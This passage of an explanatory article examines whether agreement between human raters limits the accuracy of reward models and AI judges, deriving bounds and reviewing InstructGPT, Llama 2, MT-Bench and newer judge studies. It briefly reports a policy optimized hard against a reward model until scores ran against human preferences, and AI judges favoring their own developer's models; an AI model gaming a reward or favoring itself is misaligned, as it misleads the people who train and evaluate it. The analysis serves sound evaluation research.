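- how the researchers averaged the results, and a standard error that allows for comparisons from the same ranking, conversation or rater
- each rater's labels before any filtering, with anonymous codes for the rater, the prompt and the conversation.

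Readers who have the individual labels can apply their own rule for ties, choose another average and recalculate the margin of error. But they can't tell from the labels alone why those comparisons received a second rating, so the researchers have to explain that.

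## Whether human agreement limits reward models and AI judges

The highest accuracy a model can reach in predicting people's choices is usually above the rate at which two people agree, though researchers often treat that rate as a ceiling. On their view, if two people make the same choice on only 73% of comparisons, no model can predict people's choices more than 73% of the time. *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions* (2023) gives this as a reason for comparing a model with human raters, then reports that GPT-4 agreed with the reference grades more than the experts did. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a study in which models scored 67% on F1, a measure of classification accuracy, and people scored 57%. Such results look paradoxical only if the agreement rate is assumed to be the ceiling.

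### The range of best possible accuracy

Suppose a share *p* of all raters prefers the more popular answer in a comparison. Two random raters agree if both choose that answer or both choose the other one, which has probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². A model that always names the popular answer matches a random rater with probability *p*. The model's advantage is

*p* − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] = (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1),

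which is never negative, because *p* is at least one half. If 80% of people prefer answer A, two of them agree 68% of the time, while a model that names A matches 80% of them. When two people are compared, either of them may depart from the popular choice, but the model never does.

A published agreement rate averages over comparisons with different values of *p*, and the same average can come from very different mixes. Let *d* = 2*p* − 1 be the popular answer's lead, so that an 80–20 split has a lead of 0.6. Agreement on the comparison is then (1 + *d*²)/2, and the best possible accuracy is (1 + *d*)/2. If average agreement is *A*, the average of *d*² is 2*A* − 1. The average of *d* is at least as large, because *d* never exceeds 1, and it is at most the square root of 2*A* − 1. The best possible accuracy therefore lies between

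*A* and [1 + √(2*A* − 1)] / 2.

If two human raters agree 73% of the time, the highest rate at which a model can agree with a single rater is between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons. It is 73% if people are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 54%, because a model can match a rater only half the time on an even split. It is 84% if every comparison divides people 84 to 16.

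| Agreement between two raters | Lowest value of the ceiling | Highest value of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63% | 75% |
| 67% | 67% | 79% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
| 77% | 77% | 87% |
| 81% | 81% | 89% |

Real comparisons vary in difficulty, but not so sharply that each is either unanimous or evenly split, so the true ceiling is probably somewhere inside the range. Collecting a fourth rating per comparison would help narrow the range, but a third wouldn't, because with only two options, the pairwise agreement rate already determines how often three raters all agree.

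*TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, uses a similar conversion for three possible labels to turn 71.7% agreement between people into a "human reliability ceiling" of 83.9%. The conversion assumes that every item is equally hard, which predicts that all three raters agree on about 59% of items, matching the observed rate. But the data would fit almost as well if people were unanimous on 43% of items and evenly split between two labels on the rest. All three would then agree on 57.5% of items, and the ceiling would be only 71.7%. The model in the study matched people 60.3% of the time, well below both ceilings.

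### Assumptions behind the range

The calculation assumes that raters from one population choose independently between two answers, with no ties. It also assumes that each test label comes from one rater in that population, and that the test comparisons are as hard as those used to measure agreement. If ties count as a third label, a model that always picks the most popular label for each comparison still does at least as well as a second rater, but the upper end of the range changes.

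A model that receives information about the person choosing can exceed the range. If half of all people always prefer short answers and the other half always prefer long ones, two random people agree half the time, yet a model given each person's preference could predict every choice. The limit would then be how consistently each person repeats a choice. Ordinary reward models don't receive information about who is choosing.

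The ceiling also rises when the test labels combine several people's votes. If every comparison divides people 84 to 16, a model that always picks the more popular answer matches the majority of three raters 93% of the time. Accuracy against majority labels is therefore not directly comparable with agreement between two individuals.

### Reward models beside human agreement

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT's reward models could predict the preferences of labelers they weren't trained on. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group with three random seeds. The models correctly predicted 72.4 ± 0.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% of those made by labelers in the held-out group. The held-out labelers had presumably all been screened, since the unscreened ones produced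 no training data.

The 2.8-point drop suggests that the models learned some preferences particular to their own labelers, so treating all labelers as one population is only approximately right. But the drop is small, and most of what the models learned also applied to other labelers.

| Reward model | Test labels | Accuracy | Agreement between two labelers | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
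| InstructGPT | Labelers in the training groups | 72.4% | 72.6% | 73% to 84% |
| InstructGPT | Labelers in the held-out group | 69.6% | 72.6% | 73% to 84% |
| OpenAI summarization, 6.7 billion parameters | News summaries | 66.5% | 66.9% | 67% to 79% |
| Llama 2 helpfulness | OpenAI's summarization data | 75.5% | 72% | 72% to 83% |

The models in the first three rows may have had as many as 11 to 14 points of accuracy left to gain, even though their accuracy is just below human agreement and so appears to have reached a limit. The InstructGPT comparison has a further weakness, because the rule for handling ties in the 72.6% figure is unknown.

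In the last row, a reward model scores above the labelers' agreement rate. Meta trained it partly on public preference data, including OpenAI's. A model can score above the agreement rate, but some or all of the 3.5-point difference may be because the test comparisons were easier than those on which OpenAI measured agreement.

The summarization model had trained only on comparisons of Reddit summaries, so its result on news tests how well its preferences transfer. Stiennon and colleagues also found that its errors differed from people's. When labelers made small edits to improve some summaries, the model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people (84.1%). But the overall agreement rate hid a bias toward longer summaries. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4%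 for people.

Such a bias matters more in reinforcement learning than in testing. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized hard against an earlier reward model, its scores eventually became negatively correlated with labelers' preferences. The model was highly accurate on ordinary summaries, but that accuracy did not extend to the unusual ones that optimization produced.

### Llama 2 accuracy by strength of preference

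Meta reported its reward models' accuracy at each strength of preference that its labelers could record. The table shows each model's results on its own kind of test data:

| Labeler's description of the preferred answer | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
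| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

This drop would be expected if people divide more evenly over similar answers, because the highest accuracy a model can reach then falls toward 50%. But a model could also miss small differences that most people would notice. Without an agreement figure for these comparisons, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from each cause. The helpfulness model scored 75.5% on the summarization data and 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, so its 63.2% is not a sign of a poor model.

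### A floor under agreement in the HH data

A reward model's accuracy also gives a lower bound on human agreement. If a model predicts single raters' choices with accuracy *m*, the ceiling must be at least *m*, so two raters must agree at least [1 + (2*m* − 1)²]/2 of the time. Anthropic never published how often two of its crowdworkers agreed, but a Llama 2 reward model's 72.0% accuracy on the helpfulness data implies at least about 60%, and the Llama 2 safety model's 74.7% on the harmlessness data implies at least about 62%. Both lower bounds depend on the same assumptions as the ceiling, and the true rates could be much higher.

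Anthropic's results suggest that a model can learn from inconsistent labels without reproducing all the inconsistency. On 320 comparisons labeled by the company's researchers, its largest preference model (its name for a reward model) agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The model agreed even more often with the crowdworkers, whose choices it was trained on. This is probably because training on many people's labels captures their shared preferences and averages out individual mistakes. With only 320 comparisons, however, the model's slight advantage over the crowdworkers could be due to chance.

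### GPT-4 and the MT-Bench experts

Zheng and colleagues made the best-known claim that an AI judge matches human agreement. Their 2023 results for GPT-4 are:

| MT-Bench comparisons | GPT-4 and an expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| First turn, ties counted | 66% | 63% |
| Second turn, ties counted | 66% | 67% |
| First turn, ties excluded | 85% | 81% |
| Second turn, ties excluded | 85% | 82% |

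In three of the four rows, GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, but its lead was no larger than a judge could get by always choosing the most popular answer. If experts agree with each other 81% of the time, such a judge would match a random expert between 81% and 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues explain the effect with an example in which three people vote A, A and B, and a judge that votes A matches them twice as often as they match each other.

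They therefore propose a different upper limit, the agreement between an expert and the experts' majority. On the first turn, this is 81% with ties counted and 90% with ties excluded, both above GPT-4's figures. This limit is too high because the majority includes the expert's own vote, so an expert who casts the only vote on a question always agrees with the majority.

The 85% also leaves out difficult cases, because excluding ties removed every pair on which GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. These changes were more common when the models were similar. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 98.8% of questions when comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on 67.5% when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude. Excluding the experts' ties probably removed many close comparisons too, but not necessarily the same ones.

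### Newer AI judges

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare how well newer AI judges agree with people and how well people agree with each other. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts and a grader based on GPT-5 chose between a model's work and a human professional's. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and AI judges marked whether answers to professional questions met each criterion in a rubric. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a judge decided whether responses violated particular rules. In *MKA* (2026), people and a judge passed or failed AI agents' work on separate criteria.

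| Study | Statistic | Judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Agreement with half credit for a tie against a preference | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *PRBench*, o4-mini | Cohen's kappa | 0.603 | 0.589 |
| *PRBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cohen's kappa | 0.535 | 0.589 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Percent agreement | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| *MKA* | Percent agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% |

Of these, only GDPval measures preferences between two answers, and its judge falls 5 points short of human agreement. The two GDPval figures don't cover exactly the same items, since agreement between people requires at least two human grades and agreement with the judge requires only one. The judge also agreed less with experts when it assessed the work of OpenAI's stronger models. The GDPval paper links this to earlier evidence that models favor their own responses. A judge whose average agreement is close to the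 human figure could still distort a ranking if its errors fall mainly on one developer's models.

*MKA* describes its judge as matching 96.4% of the human ceiling, which is the judge's rate of agreement with people divided by people's rate of agreement with each other. The judge disagreed with a person on 3.8% of verdicts, while people disagreed with each other on 0.2%, so the judge disagreed about 19 times as often. When people are nearly unanimous, this ratio makes a judge look closer to them than it is.

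"Human-level" can also be a loose category. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 AI judges on 1,994 items and placed 27 of them in its top tier. The kappa between people was 0.801, and the tier includes judges with a kappa as low as 0.753.

### Comparing a judge with a majority

Some studies compare an AI judge's agreement with the majority of raters to the agreement between two individual raters. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a higher figure for the judge, but warns that the comparison "is not symmetric" because a majority vote removes some of the individual raters' noise.

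*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) shows how much an AI judge's agreement rate can rise when the judge is compared with the majority instead of with individual raters. People and an AI judge chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Two people agreed 56.0% of the time, while the judge agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time. The majority contained 65.2% of the votes on average, so no judge could have matched individual raters more often than that. If this judge agreed equally often with narrow and wide majorities, it matched an individual 0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348, or about 57%, of the time. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the judge tended to agree more often with larger majorities. Nearly all of the judge's apparent 16-point lead therefore comes from comparing it with the majority.

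A fairer test in the same study removed one person at a time, then compared both that person and the judge with the remaining people. The judge agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the removed person did in 84.1% of these comparisons. This is good evidence that the judge predicted typical opinions of persuasiveness better than most individuals did.

### Why matching people is different from judging well

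Suppose 70% of raters prefer a fluent answer because they overlook a factual error in it. Two randomly chosen raters then agree 58% of the time. An AI judge that catches the error agrees with only 30% of raters, while one that overlooks it agrees with 70%, so the better judge of quality has the lower agreement. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) formally distinguishes agreement with human labels from accuracy against a correct label that nobody observes, and notes that many benchmarks have conflated the two.

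Random verdicts can seem to agree reasonably well with human raters when the raters disagree with each other. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, point out that if two raters disagree, a third label cannot lower agreement further. When there are only two options, any verdict matches one of the two raters, so a coin flip scores 50% on comparisons where the raters' agreement with each other is zero. The researchers recommend reporting results separately for items on which people agree and items on which they don't.

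Elangovan and colleagues examined MT-Bench comparisons between three pairs of models, using only comparisons with at least three human votes. Where the votes were unanimous, GPT-4 matched them 85%, 57% and 91% of the time for the three pairs, or on about 40 of 51 comparisons in all. They take gaps like these between GPT-4 and unanimous human raters as a sign of systematic machine errors that human disagreement normally hides.

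That conclusion needs a fairer human benchmark. The raters agree 100% of the time on these comparisons because only unanimous votes were selected, and a new rater might disagree with them. If every comparison divided people 84 to 16, three raters would still be unanimous on 59% of comparisons, and a fourth would match them on only 83% of those. GPT-4's 78%, measured on such a small sample, is not clearly worse than that 83%.

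Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether AI judges make different kinds of errors from humans. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 language models do the same. Recent models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on the texts that divided people. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts and the classification rules. They prepared those rules with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, which may have made the rules easier for it to follow.

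In the drug discovery study, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from the human majority on completeness for 7 of 30 questions, and gave the stricter score every time. A panel of people with independent errors would usually be stricter on some questions and more lenient on others.

If a study finds that an AI judge agrees with individual raters as often as they agree with each other on the same items, the judge can reasonably replace one rater on similar items. It is then useful for estimating which of two models people generally prefer, as long as its errors do not favor either model.

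Running an AI judge more times is a poor substitute for adding human raters, because the judge repeats its systematic errors. Elangovan and colleagues collected 20 labels per item from Claude 3 Sonnet on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, using settings chosen to make its answers vary. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.96 for the model's labels and 0.70 for the human labels. On items where all five people agreed, the model's majority label differed from theirs 11% of the time.
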